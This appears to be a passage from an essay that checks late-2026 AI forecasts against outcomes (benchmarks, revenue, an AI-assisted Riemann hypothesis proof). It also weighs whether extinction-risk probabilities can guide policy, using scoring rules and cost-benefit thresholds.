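LEAP's panelists made a similar mistake in the spring of 2026. They predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview.

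The length would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, and that rate was METR's long-run trend. Since 2024 it had been doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate it would reach about 6.4 hours by December. The panelists seem to have relied on the long-run trend. That is sensible when the recent data might be a fluke, but by 2026 the faster trend had lasted two years.

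Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, had predicted 6 hours. His other forecasts were less accurate. In August 2025 he thought AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert on the panel had expected 75% by 2030.

In October 2026 Todd reviewed how different groups' forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, by a little. Developments that these executives expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Revenue growth surprised people as much as benchmark results did. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end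 of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted overall progress that was too fast, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he lists his own failures, and the XPT and LEAP results support the same conclusion. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may turn out too high.

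One of his explanations is that people who saw a score rise by two points tended to expect another two points. On many benchmarks, however, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A form could easily include a chart of past scores on a logarithmic axis next to the answer box, which might have prevented some of these errors.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a 60% forecast

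The most striking test so far comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. Their median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the remaining six, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof.

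AI has helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, 14 years before the date by which the experts gave this a 60% chance of happening. LEAP's question may not yet resolve to "yes", though, because its rules set two conditions. The Clay Institute must credibly report that someone has found a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably beyond what people could have done without AI.

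The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) refers to the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" and calls it a moment "of enormous historic significance". That arguably meets the first condition. But the update also says that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous, and defends an "unhurried" evaluation for the prize. No verdict from five mathematicians has appeared, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have settled the question.

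Many of the panelists with low forecasts argued that 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible, whatever AI could do, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. LEAP's rules don't mention an award, so these panelists had probably misread them. If the organizers did wait for an award, a proof from November 2026 would count as "no" for 2027 but could still count as "yes" for 2030. The 10% forecast for 2027 therefore reflects expectations about both the mathematics and when a committee would make an award.

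If the answer is "yes" for every date, a forecaster who gave the experts' median answers would score 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The 2040 score is decent because the forecaster would have given a 60% chance to an event that happened. One event can't show whether 60% was too low, since events with a 60% chance often happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts on unrelated subjects.

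The timing is more informative. Someone who spread the 10% evenly from September 2025 to the end of 2027 would have put only about a 5% chance on the period before the announcement. A panel that answers dozens of questions a year should see some surprises of that size, so one such surprise is not a serious failure. It looks worse next to FrontierMath and the Olympiad, where forecasters also expected too little progress, although a person who underestimates AI's mathematical ability will get all of these questions wrong.

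A single event can still be strong evidence for one person's view over another's if they disagreed sharply. A quarter of the experts gave at most 3% for 2027, while a tenth gave at least 44.5%. Suppose a reader had thought that Ana, at 3%, and Ben, at 44.5%, were equally likely to understand the subject. Ben gave the actual outcome about 15 times as much probability as Ana did, so the reader should now favour his view by about 15 to 1. The outcome supports Ben's view of AI and mathematics, but only weakly supports his other beliefs.

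Recent news improved the forecasts less than one might expect. In September 2026, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Yet according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Zvi quotes, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, forecasters still expected it to remain unsolved until 2035. People inside Anthropic presumably knew more. When a company keeps the relevant facts secret, a panel of outsiders will be late to update its forecasts, however carefully it reasons.

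### Are the extinction estimates baseless?

All of these checks concern events that people can observe and count. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction through AI are a different matter and are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk repeated their case in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's ">10%". (Narayanan is also one of the authors of LEAP's first report, so he has no objection to forecasting AI as such.)

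They consider three grounds for trusting a probability. The first is past frequency. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash because millions have driven before, but extinction through AI has never happened, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. The second is a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid without having seen one hit, because they can count asteroids and calculate orbits, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is the judgment of people who have been right about similar things before, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. In Shendruk's view, averaging many such guesses doesn't help, since it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

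Her comparison with religious prophecies of the end of the world, which she says have been wrong 100% of the time, is weaker. It is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but people can only check a forecast of extinction if it has failed, so this record would look the same whether the risk was large or small.

Scoring rules make the problem harder than it first appears. If an event has a true probability of $p$ and a forecaster answers $q$, the expected Brier score is

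$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. Someone who answers 70% when the true probability is 60% gets a penalty of 0.01. Someone who answers 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 gets a penalty of about 0.0001, though the answer is a hundred times too high. A person could therefore exaggerate every small risk a hundredfold and still rank among the best forecasters in a tournament. Detecting this would take about 300 unrelated events to which the person had given 1%. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

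### Deciding without a good number

The usual reply is that governments have to decide something. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing has acted as though the risk were too small to matter.

Often it doesn't need a precise number. Suppose that a safety programme costs the United States $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction through AI. American regulators typically treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million, and there are about 330 million Americans. Counting only their lives, the programme is worth the money if the risk is above

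$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{0.1 \times 330\text{ million} \times \$10\text{ million}} \approx 3\text{ in a million}.$$

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts both gave estimates far above this threshold, so they could support the programme without settling their disagreement. If a long pause in AI development cost $10 trillion and halved the risk, the threshold would be about 0.6%, which lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. A government would therefore most want reliable estimates when deciding on expensive policies.

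Even the cheap programme is partly open to the objection. The college graduates who gave the Forecasting Research Institute their answers as odds had a median estimate of 1 in 30 million, about a hundred times below the threshold. The argument requires some reason to think the risk isn't that small. That reason has to come from the arguments about AI, because a survey can't provide it when its results depend so much on the answer format.

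Narayanan and Kapoor would also say that needing an estimate doesn't make a bad one useful, and that governments can choose policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This seems right, but it doesn't help with a proposal like a pause, which is a good idea at some levels of risk and a serious mistake at others.

Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. That complaint doesn't affect whether the numbers are right, and a shared list can include statements about both extinction and current harms. The AI Incident Database, which she cites, has collected more than 1,600 incidents, and forecasts about such incidents are much easier to score than forecasts about extinction.

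### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The second reply is that people who give extinction estimates on a list also predict benchmark scores, revenue and accidents. Within a few years, readers can see who was right about those.

Someone who accepts LEAP's conditional forecasts for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, should raise their overall estimate if AI keeps beating their near-term forecasts, because rapid progress then looks more likely. But no benchmark tests the 2% and the 10%. Those depend on whether people can control very capable AI, and a forecaster can be excellent at predicting FrontierMath scores without any insight into that.

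Few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. In 2023, Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting tournaments first identified superforecasters, and three colleagues checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists on nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than generalists did, but specialists on borders had no such advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for border changes, where expertise hadn't helped with the shorter forecasts.

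This is encouraging for short-range checks, because early accuracy was a sign that a group's knowledge would last. But Tetlock and his colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. In most years no country builds its first bomb and no border moves, so "nothing will happen" is usually a good forecast even over 25 years. It has been a very bad forecast for AI. The nuclear specialists could also study earlier cases, from the Soviet Union to Pakistan, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of extinction have no such cases to study.

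Even if accuracy does carry over, it helps only when one side has been more accurate than the other. In the XPT, people with high estimates of extinction risk were not clearly better or worse at the near-term questions than people with low ones. In Epoch AI's comparison, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about how much the tests reveal. One might take a score of 90% as a sign that machines will soon do everything, while the other takes it as a sign that the test was too easy.
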